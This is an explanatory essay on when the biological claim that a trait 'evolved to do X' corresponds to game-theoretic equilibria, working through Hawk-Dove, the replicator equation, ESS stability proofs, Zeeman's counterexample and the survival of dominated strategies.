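# When does "it evolved to do X" match an equilibrium? Purpose in biology and the solution concepts of game theory

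## What do "it evolved to do X" and "it is an equilibrium" each claim?

Biologists often explain a trait by what it is for. They say, for example, that a cactus has spines to deter herbivores, or that a frog calls to attract a mate. Philosophers call this a teleological explanation, and in evolutionary biology it usually takes the form "it evolved to do X". Evolutionary game theorists make a different kind of claim about many of the same traits. They treat behaviors as strategies in a game scored by reproductive success, and look for equilibria, which are roughly states in which no alternative strategy would do better than those already in use.

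"It evolved to do X" and "it is an equilibrium" are claims about different things, but it is easy to infer one from the other. If a certain level of aggression is an equilibrium, it may seem natural to add that the animals evolved to be that aggressive, or to reason in the other direction. This is sometimes harmless, but whether one claim can replace the other depends on details that both phrases leave out.

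### Functions and side effects

The male túngara frog of Central America calls at night from shallow water. The call attracts females, but also fringe-lipped bats, which eat frogs, and blood-sucking midges, which find their hosts by sound. Hundreds of midges can attack a male within half an hour. In *Variation in sexual signals and defensive strategies elicits receiver-dependent shifts in attractiveness* (Leavell, Aparicio and colleagues, 2025), 32 females chose between pairs of loudspeakers playing different calls over a pool. When the calling rate rose by one standard deviation, the odds that a female chose that speaker rose by a factor of 2.6. Earlier work had linked faster and more elaborate calling to greater attractiveness to both females and bats.

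So the call reliably attracts both females and bats, partly through the same features. Yet nobody would say that frogs evolved to call in order to feed bats. The call's function is to attract females, and attracting bats is a side effect that harms the frog. This distinction can't depend on how regularly each effect occurs, since both occur regularly, or on whether the effect is useful to somebody, since bats benefit from finding the frog.

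Ayala (1970) argues in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* that a teleological explanation must claim both that a trait contributes to some result and that this contribution is the reason the trait is there. A peacock's display helps the peacock find a mate and also pleases people, but peacocks don't have the display because it pleases people.

Put that way, the claim can seem to require backward causation, because attracting a mate comes after the call it is supposed to explain. This is a standard complaint against purpose in biology, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) records. The selected-effect theory avoids the problem by explaining a trait through its past effects. In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of its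 being there. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, explained the "because" in terms of copying. Roughly, a trait has a function when it is a copy of earlier traits that actually performed that function, and it exists partly because they did. Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defended the version that gives the theory its name, on which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. On this account, a male frog calls tonight because his ancestors' calls drew females, and those females had sons that called. The calls also drew bats, but that only hindered the spread of calling.

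Philosophers still argue about the theory. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, doubt that it works when a trait's advantage depends on how common the trait is. But the theory is still the most natural reading of "evolved to", and it makes the phrase a claim about history.

If chance produced a molecule-for-molecule double of a living person, the double's heart would pump as well as the original's. Millikan accepted that, on her theory, this heart would have no function, because it wasn't copied from anything and no past pumping explains why it exists. Many people find this hard to accept, but her theory does explain how a trait can fail at its function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, and a mating display that attracts no one is still a mating display, because their functions come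 from what ancestral hearts and displays did.

Some philosophers define a trait's function without its history, as what the trait is now disposed to contribute to survival and reproduction. That definition is closer to how game theorists think, and it is a good one, but it is hard to see what the word "evolved" would add to it. Definitions that include history leave open which period counts. Feathers may have spread first because they helped in courtship, later because they kept their owners warm, and later still because they helped in flight. "Feathers evolved to do X" could therefore be true for one period and false for another.

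### Strategies, payoffs and equilibria

Game theory began as a theory of people who calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) credits the geneticist R. C. Lewontin with first explicitly applying it to evolution, in 1961, though R. A. Fisher had used the same logic without its terms in his 1930 argument about the ratio of sons to daughters. The idea reached a wide audience in 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price published "The Logic of Animal Conflict", a paper on why animals fight the way they do.

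A game in this sense needs players, a list of strategies, and a payoff for each combination of strategies. The players don't need to think. Bacteria respond to one another's signals but, as O'Connor notes in *Games in the Philosophy of Biology*, they don't deliberate. In biology, a strategy is a heritable way of behaving, and the payoff is fitness, meaning expected reproductive success. Natural selection takes the place of calculation, because strategies with higher payoffs leave more copies.

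A payoff is the net result of all a strategy's effects, whereas a function is one effect picked out from them. A frog's payoff from calling at a given rate, for example, combines the matings it gains with the risk from bats and the blood it loses to midges. Two populations could have identical payoffs for quite different reasons, and a game theorist would analyse them in the same way.

The situation is a game because selection is frequency-dependent, meaning that how well a strategy does depends on how common it and its rivals are, not only on its design. Let π(*a* | *b*) be the payoff to an individual playing *a* against an opponent playing *b*. A strategy is a best response if it does at least as well as any other against what the rest of the population does. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which every strategy in use is a best response. The equilibrium is strict if every deviation does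 worse.

A mutant strategy can take over a population at a Nash equilibrium, because "at least as well" allows ties. Take a game with two strategies, S and T, in which two S players who meet earn 2 each and players in any other pairing earn 1 each. If everyone plays T, a lone S mutant earns 1, the same as everyone else, so all-T is a Nash equilibrium. But the mutant is at no disadvantage, and once there are a few S players, some of them meet and earn 2, so S starts to spread.

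Maynard Smith and Price closed the gap with the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that, once common, does better than any rare mutant strategy. Suppose nearly everyone plays σ and a small share ε of the population plays a mutant strategy μ. With random encounters, the payoffs are

- resident: (1 − ε) π(σ | σ) + ε π(σ | μ)
- mutant: (1 − ε) π(μ | σ) + ε π(μ | μ)

When ε is tiny, almost every opponent is a resident, so the terms with (1 − ε) settle the matter unless they tie. If they tie, the rare encounters with mutants decide. That gives the two conditions in the definition. For every mutant strategy μ different from σ:

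1. π(σ | σ) ≥ π(μ | σ)
2. if π(σ | σ) = π(μ | σ), then π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ)

Condition 1 requires σ to be a best response to itself, so every ESS is a Nash equilibrium. All-T fails condition 2. A strict Nash equilibrium automatically satisfies it because no other strategy does equally well against the equilibrium strategy. For standard games with finitely many strategies, the two conditions also guarantee a threshold, the same for all mutants, such that residents always do better than mutants when the mutants' share of the population is below it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this result to Hofbauer and colleagues.

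These definitions cover payoffs and alternatives, but not how the population reached its current state. O'Connor notes that the ESS in particular is a static concept, even though biologists use it to study evolution, because one can find a game's evolutionarily stable strategies without specifying any process of change. If a biologist bred strains in the laboratory and released them in the right proportions, the population would be at a Nash equilibrium the same day. A population of Millikan's accidental doubles could also be at an equilibrium, even though such doubles can't have functions.

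To put change back in, one needs a model of the process. The usual choice is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax]

Here xᵢ is the share of the population playing strategy *i*, and xᵢ′ is the rate at which that share changes. The matrix A holds the payoffs, (Ax)ᵢ is the average payoff to strategy *i* against the current population, and x·Ax is the average payoff over everyone. So a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. The model assumes a very large population, random encounters and offspring that play their parent's strategy. Some versions also divide the right-hand side by mean fitness, which changes the speed of evolution but not its direction. Theorems relate the states that this equation leads to with Nash equilibria and evolutionarily stable strategies, but the relationship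 is not simple.

### Hawks and Doves

The standard example comes from Maynard Smith and Price. Two animals contest a resource worth V in fitness. A Hawk attacks until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A Dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the resource or suffering an injury that lowers its fitness by C, so the average change in fitness for each is (V − C)/2. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets the whole resource. Two Doves share it.

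Let V = 2 and C = 8, so that an injury costs four times what the prize is worth. The payoffs to the animal named on the left are then:

| | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

(A payoff of −3 doesn't mean minus three offspring. The payoffs are changes to a baseline fitness that everyone shares, and the baseline cancels out of the replicator equation.)

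If everyone is a Dove, a Hawk mutant earns 2 where the Doves earn 1, so Hawks spread. If everyone is a Hawk, a Dove mutant earns 0 where the Hawks earn −3, so Doves spread. Neither strategy is a best response to itself. With a share *p* of Hawks in the population, a Hawk earns on average −3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 5*p*, and a Dove earns 1 − *p*. Both earn 0.75 when *p* = 1/4. In general, the two payoffs are equal when *p* = V/C.

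| Share of Hawks | Hawk earns | Dove earns | Population mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 (a lone mutant) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 (a lone mutant) | −3 |

The mixture is stable. For this game the replicator equation reduces to *p*′ = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 4*p*), which is positive when *p* is between 0 and 1/4 and negative when it is between 1/4 and 1. Push the share of Hawks a little way off one quarter in either direction and selection brings it back, which makes the mixture an asymptotically stable state. (The rate is also zero at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1, but only because one type is absent there and so has nothing to grow from.)

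Every individual in the mixture is also playing a best response. A Hawk that switched to Dove would still earn 0.75, and so would a Dove that switched to Hawk. So this is a Nash equilibrium, though not a strict one.

Yet everyone is worse off than they could be. The population's mean payoff is *p*(2 − 5*p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 − 4*p*², which is highest, at 1, when there are no Hawks. Selection will not keep the population there. If 10% of the animals are Hawks, the mean payoff is 0.96. The Hawks get a higher payoff than the Doves, so they increase until the mean has dropped to 0.75. Selection favours the strategy with the higher payoff at each step, but each step lowers the mean. This happens because a Hawk's gain from meeting a Dove comes partly from the Dove's loss, and because Hawks injure each other more often as their numbers grow.

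"One quarter Hawks" can describe two different populations, and the difference matters for what evolved. In one, a quarter of the animals are Hawks for life and the rest are Doves for life. In the other, all the animals are alike, and each plays Hawk in a random quarter of its contests. Someone counting fights would record the same proportions and average payoff in both cases.

The ESS definition applies differently to the two populations, because it tests a strategy that everyone plays. Where the animals are fixed Hawks and fixed Doves, neither strategy is an ESS, since a population of either one alone could be invaded by the other. Only the mixture is stable. Where the animals randomise, they all play the same strategy, "play Hawk with probability 1/4", and it is an ESS. Any mutant that plays Hawk with some other probability *q* earns 0.75 against the residents, which is also what residents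 earn against each other, so condition 1 ends in a tie. Against the mutant, a resident earns 1.25 − 2*q* and another mutant earns 1 − 4*q*². The resident's advantage is 4(*q* − 1/4)², which is positive for every *q* other than 1/4. Mutants that are more aggressive than the residents do each other more damage, and mutants that are more peaceful give up more to the residents than the residents give up to them.

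An ESS is safe from invasion in this game, but selection against mutants is weak while they are rare. If 1% of a randomising population turned into pure Hawks, the residents' advantage would be 0.01 × 2.25, or about 0.02 on a payoff of 0.75.

### Three candidate translations

Taken literally, neither statement implies the other. The population mixed in the laboratory is at an equilibrium but has no history of selection. Conversely, suppose the Hawks in the 10% Hawk population have been spreading from a single mutant because attacking wins them resources. Under the selected-effect theory, winning resources is then a good candidate for what their aggression evolved to do, yet the population is far from equilibrium.

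Still, people who say that a trait evolved to do X usually mean something about the present as well. They expect selection to have finished most of its work and to have left the trait in good order. If so, there should be some property of the population now that goes with the claim about its past. Game theory has at least three candidates:

1. Each individual plays a best response to what the others do.
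2. No rare mutant can invade the strategy.
3. The population sits at a local optimum, a state from which no small change raises the quantity being maximised.

In the Hawk–Dove game, every animal plays a best response at the one-quarter mark, whether the animals are fixed types or randomisers. The randomising strategy also resists invasion. With fixed types, only the mixture does, which is awkward for "evolved to" because a mixture is not a trait of any animal. We can ask what a Hawk's aggression is for, but it's much less clear what it would mean to ask what the three-to-one ratio is for.

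Calling a state a local optimum is incomplete without saying which quantity is maximised, and whose. The state with one-quarter Hawks is a local optimum for an individual's own payoff, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed, but only because a best response can't be improved by any change, large or small. It is not a local optimum for the population's mean payoff. Reducing the share of Hawks from 25% to 20% would raise the mean from 0.75 to 0.84, and the mean would keep rising as the share fell to zero, but selection holds the share at 25%. A biologist who says that these animals evolved to fight as much as they do may be right in the sense that their behaviour is a best response, and also in the sense that it resists invasion if the animals randomise, but would be wrong to conclude that this much fighting is good for them as a group.

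## When does selection lead to a Nash equilibrium or an evolutionarily stable strategy?

Under the replicator equation, a mixed population of Hawks and Doves moves to one-quarter Hawks, where every animal is playing a best response. This agreement between selection and equilibrium follows from the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory, a group of general results that connect a game's Nash equilibria to the states where selection can leave a population.

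Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, set out the theorem for the replicator equation, along with a companion result about the ESS. The theorem concerns rest points, meaning states in which no strategy's share is changing. A rest point is stable if populations that start close enough to it stay close, and asymptotically stable if they also return to it. The main results are:

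- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
- Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.
- If a population starts with every strategy present and converges to some state, that state is a Nash equilibrium.
- Every ESS is asymptotically stable.

None of these implications holds in reverse, and each failure rules out a tempting inference about what a trait evolved to do.

### A population can stand still for lack of alternatives

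At a Nash equilibrium, every strategy in use earns the same payoff, because a strategy that earned less than another would not be a best response. That payoff is therefore the population average. Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share of the population changes only if it earns more or less than the average, so the shares of the strategies in use stay constant. A strategy that nobody plays stays at zero because it has no players to leave offspring.

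This last point is why the reverse fails. Any population of a single type is a rest point, even if that type is the worst one available. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators might get 3 each and two defectors 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff against either kind of opponent. Yet under the replicator equation, a population of only cooperators stays that way until a defector appears.

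So a trait's long persistence is weak evidence that the trait is useful. Selection may have maintained it against alternatives, or no alternatives may have arisen. To say that the trait evolved to do X, a biologist needs some reason to think that alternatives arose and did worse.

### Stability implies best response, but not the reverse

If a rest point is not a Nash equilibrium, some strategy would earn more than the population average there. Nobody is playing that strategy, since all the strategies in use at a rest point earn exactly the average. If a few individuals start playing it, they earn more than the average by at least some fixed margin as long as the population stays near the rest point, because payoffs change smoothly with the population's composition. Their share grows exponentially, and the population moves away. The rest point is therefore unstable, so a stable rest point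 must be a Nash equilibrium.

This part of the theorem is probably the most useful for claims about purpose. If a biologist disturbs a population and it stays close to where it was, she can infer that each behaviour in use is a best response without measuring payoffs. The inference covers only the alternatives that her disturbances included. For example, a population of cooperators would look stable if she never introduced a defector.

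Inferring stability from best responses is much less safe. In the game with strategies S and T, where S players gain only from meeting each other, all-T is a Nash equilibrium. But if a share *x* of the population plays S, the replicator equation becomes *x*′ = *x*²(1 − *x*), which is positive whenever both strategies are present, so S takes over. The takeover is slow at first. S takes about 100 units of time to go from 1% of the population to half, while a strategy with a constant advantage of 1 would take fewer than 5.

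A Nash equilibrium can be more fragile than that. Suppose individuals earn 1 if they and their partner both go left or both go right, and 0 otherwise. If exactly half the population goes left, everyone earns 0.5 on average and nobody could do better by switching. If 51% go left, they earn 0.51 on average and the others earn 0.49, so the majority grows until everyone goes left. We would not expect to find a real population at the even split, even though every member would be playing a best response.

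A calculation that an observed behaviour is a best response therefore doesn't show that selection is maintaining it, let alone that selection produced it. Requiring a strict Nash equilibrium would ensure asymptotic stability, since all deviants do worse and dwindle. But it would also exclude equilibria that are asymptotically stable without being strict, such as the mixture of one-quarter Hawks.

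### Where a population's history can end

"It evolved to do X" is a claim about history, so it is closer to the result about where populations end up than to the result about stability. If a population starts with every strategy present and converges to a state, that state must be a Nash equilibrium. The proof is similar. If the state were not a Nash equilibrium, some strategy unused there would earn more than the average. Once the population got close enough to that state, the strategy would earn more than the average from then on, so its share would keep growing. But its share must shrink to zero for the population to converge to that state.

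This doesn't make the final state stable. As *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes, a rest point can attract nearby populations without being stable, because some of them may move far away before coming back. Also, not every Nash equilibrium is the end of such a history. In the S and T game, all-T is a Nash equilibrium, but no population that starts with any S players ends there.

The result also depends on the population settling down, and some populations never do. When one does, the theorem supports the fairly strong claim that selection among these variants brought the population to a state in which every behaviour in use is a best response. The theorem can't show which of a trait's effects is the X in "it evolved to do X", because the payoff combines them all.

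### Why an ESS is stable

Taylor and Jonker (1978) proved that an ESS is stable under the replicator equation if it meets an extra technical condition. *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* (Zeeman) and *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund, 1979) later proved the result without that condition. The proof is short and uses a quantity that falls whenever the population is near the ESS but not at it.

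Let σ be the ESS, and let *x* be the shares of the strategies in some population close to it. We can write *x* as a large amount of σ and a small amount ε of something else, μ:

*x* = (1 − ε)σ + εμ

It doesn't matter whether anyone in the population actually plays σ, because payoffs depend only on the overall shares. If ε is below the threshold that comes with every ESS, σ earns more than μ in this population. The population's average payoff is a weighted average of those two payoffs, so σ earns more than the average too:

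σ·A*x* > *x*·A*x*

Next comes a measure of how far the population is from σ. Relative entropy is defined as

D(σ‖*x*) = Σ σᵢ ln(σᵢ/*x*ᵢ)

where the sum runs over the strategies that σ uses. It is zero if *x* equals σ and positive otherwise. Roughly, it measures how badly someone would be misled who expected to meet strategies in the proportions *x* but met them in the proportions σ. Only the *x*ᵢ change over time, so along the path of the replicator equation

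D′ = −Σ σᵢ*x*ᵢ′/*x*ᵢ = −Σ σᵢ[(A*x*)ᵢ − *x*·A*x*] = −(σ·A*x* − *x*·A*x*)

The bracket at the end is positive by the inequality above, so D falls everywhere near σ except at σ itself. A population that starts close enough to σ therefore stays close and converges to it.

Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund, like Zeeman, used the product of the *x*ᵢ raised to the powers σᵢ, which rises as D falls. Marc Harper stated the result in terms of relative entropy in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009). He also showed that for a state in which every strategy is in use, relative entropy is a suitable falling quantity near that state if and only if the state is an ESS.

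In the Hawk–Dove game, with a share *p* of Hawks, D falls at the rate 4(*p* − 1/4)². If the population starts with 10% Hawks, it passes through these states:

| Share of Hawks | Relative entropy to the ESS | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.092 | 0.96 |
| 0.15 | 0.034 | 0.91 |
| 0.20 | 0.007 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

Selection reliably reduces the relative entropy D here, while the animals' mean payoff gets worse. D measures the population's progress towards σ, a state that selection reaches because of differences in payoff. Calculating D requires already knowing σ, so we shouldn't conclude from the decrease in D that the population is "trying" to minimise it.

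This result implies that if a strategy meets the two ESS conditions and most of the population already plays it, selection will keep it common. The result assumes continuous change with overlapping generations. Taylor and Jonker noted that in a model with separate generations, the population can overshoot the equilibrium instead of approaching it, so an ESS need not be stable in such a model.

### A stable mixture that is not an ESS

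With only two strategies, the last implication does hold in reverse. The population can move in only two directions, and the inequality σ·A*x* > *x*·A*x* then just means that it moves towards σ. With three strategies it can also move in a spiral, and the reverse implication fails. Taylor and Jonker gave the first example. Zeeman gave another, which is more revealing:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
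|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Strategy 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Strategy 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

In a population with equal shares of all three strategies, each earns 2/3, so the even mixture is a Nash equilibrium. Its stability under small disturbances depends on the eigenvalues of the replicator equation at that point, which are (−1 ± i√2)/3. The negative real part means that small disturbances shrink, and the imaginary part means that they also rotate, so the population spirals back to the even mixture. One full turn takes about 13 units of time, by which point the disturbance is down to about 1% of its original size.

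So the even mixture is asymptotically stable, but it is not an ESS. Strategy 1 does as well against the mixture as the mixture does against itself, so they tie on condition 1. The mixture then fails condition 2, because it earns (0 − 3 − 1)/3 = −4/3 against strategy 1, while strategy 1 earns 0 against itself.

If an ESS uses every strategy, all mutants earn the same against it, so condition 1 always ends in a tie and condition 2 must hold for every mutant. Every other strategy then does worse against itself than the ESS does against it, so no other strategy is a best response to itself. Such an ESS is therefore the only one in the game, and Zeeman showed that it attracts every population that starts with all strategies present. In this game, however, strategy 1 is an ESS, because it earns 0 against itself while the other two earn −3 and −1 against it. The stable mix of all three strategies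 therefore cannot be an ESS, although it has the higher mean payoff of the game's two stable outcomes.

Zeeman explains that a population can recover from an invasion by a strategy that beats it because the invader's advantage doesn't last. If a small excess of strategy 1 is added to the even mixture, the excess at first grows by about a third. But the extra strategy 1 players hurt strategy 2 more than strategy 3, so strategy 3 spreads, and strategy 1 does very badly against strategy 3. Strategy 2 then benefits from the abundance of strategy 3, and the population continues to cycle in this way as it spirals back to the even mixture. The ESS conditions compare the residents with one mutant strategy at a time and leave out the changes that the mutant causes among the residents.

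Zeeman concluded that asymptotic stability is a better account of resistance to mutation than the ESS. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund suggested only that it might sometimes be more appropriate to study. Their counterexample was a chemical "hypercycle", in which each kind of molecule helps the next one to replicate, and the last helps the first. With three kinds, the mixture of all three attracts every population that contains them all. It is an ESS only if the square root of each of the three rates is smaller than the sum of the other two roots. Rates of 1, 1 and 1 meet this condition and rates of 1, 1 and 9 do not, but the mixture attracts the same populations in both cases.

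Observing that a population is stable therefore supports the claim that each individual plays a best response, but not the claim that no rare mutant can invade. A mutant may spread for a while before selection returns the population to its original state.

Zeeman's game also shows why the result about where populations end up requires every strategy to be present at the start. Without strategy 1, the other two settle at 5/8 strategy 2 and 3/8 strategy 3, where both earn 1.875. Strategy 1 would earn 2.25 there, so this mix is not a Nash equilibrium. A biologist who found that population might conclude that selection would change it no further, and that would be correct as long as only strategies 2 and 3 were present.

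### What if individuals can inherit a mixture?

So far every individual has inherited one of the listed strategies. Suppose instead that everyone in Zeeman's game inherits a tendency to randomise, like the second population of Hawks and Doves, and plays each strategy a third of the time. A mutant that always plays strategy 1 then takes over.

With a share *x* of such mutants, the replicator equation gives *x*′ = (4/3)*x*²(1 − *x*), which is positive whenever both types are present. In the population of fixed types, strategy 3 players could multiply and hold back the invasion. Here everyone other than the mutants plays strategy 3 a third of the time, so strategy 3 can't become more common on its own. The mutants therefore take over, whereas the population of fixed types recovers, even though the payoffs and average behaviour are the same in both.

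A strategy σ is strongly stable if, for every collection of inherited strategies, pure or mixed, that could average out to σ, the population's average strategy converges to σ whenever it starts close enough. Hofbauer and Sigmund report a theorem by Ross Cressman that a strategy is an ESS if and only if it is strongly stable. The even mixture in Zeeman's game meets this convergence condition for the three pure strategies, but not for the pair made up of the even mixture and strategy 1.

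So the ESS exactly describes stability that holds whatever mixtures individuals can inherit. This is more demanding than stability in a population of fixed types. Whether a biologist needs the stronger condition depends on how the behaviour is inherited, and they can't learn that by counting the behaviours.

### When the players have different roles

Many interactions are between individuals in different roles, such as males and females, or hosts and parasites. Modeling them requires two populations, each with its own replicator equation, whose payoffs come from interactions with the other population. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain that in such games a rest point is asymptotically stable if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium.

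The Hawk–Dove game shows how much this changes. Suppose that the contests are always between an owner of a territory and an intruder, and treat owners and intruders as two separate populations. Let *p* be the share of Hawks among the owners and *q* the share among the intruders. With the same payoffs as before,

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 4*q*)
*q*′ = *q*(1 − *q*)(1 − 4*p*)

One-quarter Hawks in both populations is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is no longer stable. If owners become slightly more aggressive, with *p* above 1/4, intruders do better by being less aggressive, so *q* falls. Owners then gain more from aggression, and *p* rises further. The stable outcomes are the two in which one side always attacks and the other always retreats. Both are strict equilibria, since an intruder facing a Hawk gets 0 if it retreats and −3 if it fights, while an owner facing a Dove gets 2 by attacking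 and only 1 by sharing.

In a single population, how residents and mutants did against the mutants could break a tie between them, which made the mixture of Hawks and Doves stable. In a two-role game, mutants among the owners never meet each other, so this can't break a tie. There is a geometrical reason too. Apart from changes of speed, the two equations move a cloud of starting states in which all strategies are present like an incompressible fluid, so the cloud can't shrink to a point.

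This also makes it hard to define an ESS for such a game. *Evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) compares three definitions and finds that they are not equivalent, although only Nash equilibria satisfy any of them. The theorem about strict equilibria avoids this problem, and according to *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) it holds for any number of populations.

When roles are separate, selection restores a state after every small disturbance if and only if each individual's behaviour is strictly better than any alternative. This makes the link to purpose unusually clear, but the behaviour is best only given what the other side does. For example, when intruders attack and owners retreat, retreating is an owner's strict best response.

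### How much depends on the replicator equation?

All these results assume the same equation. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025) describes it as still the most widely used in the field half a century after its introduction, but nobody thinks every real population follows it.

Hofbauer and Sigmund show that the folk theorem holds for any process in which strategies with higher payoffs grow faster per head. One example is a process in which individuals copy others at rates that rise non-linearly with payoff. Cressman showed that, under mild technical conditions, a well-behaved ESS is also stable under smooth processes of this kind.

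The expectation that selection eliminates strictly dominated strategies is more basic but also more fragile. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy does better in every possible population, as defecting does better than cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under the replicator equation, dominated strategies die out. If strategy *i* always earns more than strategy *j*, the ratio *x*ᵢ/*x*ⱼ grows at a proportional rate equal to the difference between their payoffs. That difference stays above some positive minimum, so the ratio grows without limit and the share of *j* goes to zero. This holds even if the population never settles down.

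Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that this fails for a large class of other processes. They assumed only four things:

1. Small changes in payoffs or shares make only small differences to how the population moves.
2. Strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow faster.
3. The population rests only at Nash equilibria.
4. If the population is not at a Nash equilibrium and an unused strategy is a best response, someone starts using it.

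For any process that satisfies all four conditions, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points. This result does not apply to the replicator equation, which violates the last two conditions, as the example of the population of cooperators shows.

Their simplest examples use a version of Rock–Paper–Scissors in which a player earns 1 for a win, loses 2 for a loss and gets nothing for a tie. Under the processes they study, the population cycles in this game. They then add a fourth strategy, a "feeble twin" of Scissors, which always earns *d* less than Scissors would against the same opponent, so Scissors strictly dominates it. One of the processes is the Smith dynamic, in which individuals switch to any strategy that currently earns more than their own, at a rate proportional to the gain. In their simulations of this process, the twin persists even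 when *d* is large compared with the 1 earned for a win. Its share keeps returning to at least 10% for values of *d* up to 0.31, and to at least 1% for values up to 0.66.

The twin survives because Scissors regularly becomes a good choice as the population cycles, and the twin is then nearly as good. Individuals who are doing badly with Paper switch to either of them, so the twin gains recruits at a rate that doesn't depend on how many players already use it. Under the replicator equation, it could grow only from its existing players, and its numbers would keep falling relative to Scissors. Even a small departure from that equation can be enough to save the twin, as in another example from the same paper, where the process is nine-tenths replicator equation and one-tenth Smith dynamic.

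Individuals in the Smith dynamic compare strategies and switch, which is a model of learning more than of genetic inheritance. If offspring inherit their parents' behaviour, a rare strategy can gain players only through its own players' reproduction and occasional mutation, so the elimination result looks reasonably secure. It is less secure for behaviour that animals learn, including by copying. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, found that dominated strategies can also survive under plausible imitation rules that favour rare or common strategies. For example, if individuals are more inclined to copy rare strategies, an inferior strategy gets more help as it nears extinction.

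Elimination is also harder to guarantee when only a mixture of other strategies dominates the inferior one. *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* (Hofbauer and Weibull, 1996) gives a condition that is sufficient for elimination in this case and essentially necessary. Whenever a mixture earns more than a strategy, the strategies in the mixture must have a higher average growth rate than that strategy. The replicator equation satisfies this condition, but many processes that reward higher payoffs don't.

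A behaviour can therefore remain common indefinitely in a population of learners even though another available behaviour is always better. Its persistence does not show that it is the best option available, even if it is good for something. But Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that this happens only while the mix of behaviours in the population keeps changing. If the population converges under a process of the kind they study, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody plays a strictly dominated strategy.

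## When does selection lead to a local optimum?

Biologists often picture selection as a climb, and this picture is exactly right for one large class of games but not for all games. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright described a landscape in which height stands for fitness and selection carries a species uphill to the nearest peak. A population at a peak is at a local optimum, because no small change would take it higher. In the Hawk–Dove game, selection takes the population downhill, because the animals' mean payoff falls as Hawks spread.

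### Partners who share a payoff

Suppose that the two individuals in an encounter always get the same payoff as each other, so that the payoff matrix A is symmetric. Hofbauer and Sigmund call these partnership games, because the players' interests coincide. Write *f*ᵢ for the average payoff to strategy *i*, which is (A*x*)ᵢ, and *m* for the population mean, which is *x*·A*x*. By the product rule, the mean changes at the rate

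*m*′ = *x*′·A*x* + *x*·A*x*′

The term *x*′·A*x* is the change that would occur if the shares of the strategies changed but each strategy's payoff stayed the same. The term *x*·A*x*′ is the effect of the payoffs themselves changing, as everyone starts to meet a different mix of partners. When A is symmetric, these two terms are equal. Putting in the replicator equation, *x*ᵢ′ = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *m*), gives

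*m*′ = 2 Σ *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *m*)*f*ᵢ = 2 Σ *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *m*)²

The last step works because the terms *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *m*) add up to zero, so subtracting *m* from the final factor doesn't change the sum. The sum on the right is the variance in payoff between strategies. The mean payoff therefore rises at a rate equal to twice the variance. It can never fall, and it stops rising only when all the strategies in use earn the same payoff.

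The game with strategies S and T is a partnership game, since two S players earn 2 each and everyone else earns 1. With a share *x* of S players the mean payoff is 1 + *x*², so it is lowest when everyone plays T. All-T is a Nash equilibrium only because a player who switches to S still earns 1. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that in partnership games a strategy is an ESS if and only if it is asymptotically stable, and if and only if it is a strict local maximum of the mean payoff. So in a partnership game, a biologist who finds an asymptotically stable population can infer that no small change in its mix of strategies would make its members better off on average.

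Selection may reach only a local maximum. If two individuals who both go left earn 2, two who both go right earn 1, and mismatched pairs earn nothing, then a population in which fewer than a third go left will evolve toward the lower maximum, where everyone goes right.

Selection on a single gene has the same mathematics. The strategies are now alleles, the alternative versions of the gene, and a "game" is the meeting of two alleles in one body. The matrix is symmetric because both alleles share the fate of that body. If mating is random and each genotype has a constant fitness, the population's mean fitness rises at twice the variance between alleles. Since each individual carries two alleles, this is also the variance between individuals that comes from adding up the separate effects of their alleles, which geneticists call the additive genetic variance. (With several interacting genes,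 mean fitness can fall.)

### Downhill in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is not a partnership game, because a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. With the payoffs given earlier, if a share *c* of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 3*c* on average and a defector earns 1 + 4*c*. Defectors always earn 1 + *c* more, so they spread. The mean payoff is 1 + 3*c* − *c*², which falls continuously from 3 to 1 as cooperation disappears. The population ends at all-defect, which is a strict Nash equilibrium and therefore an ESS.

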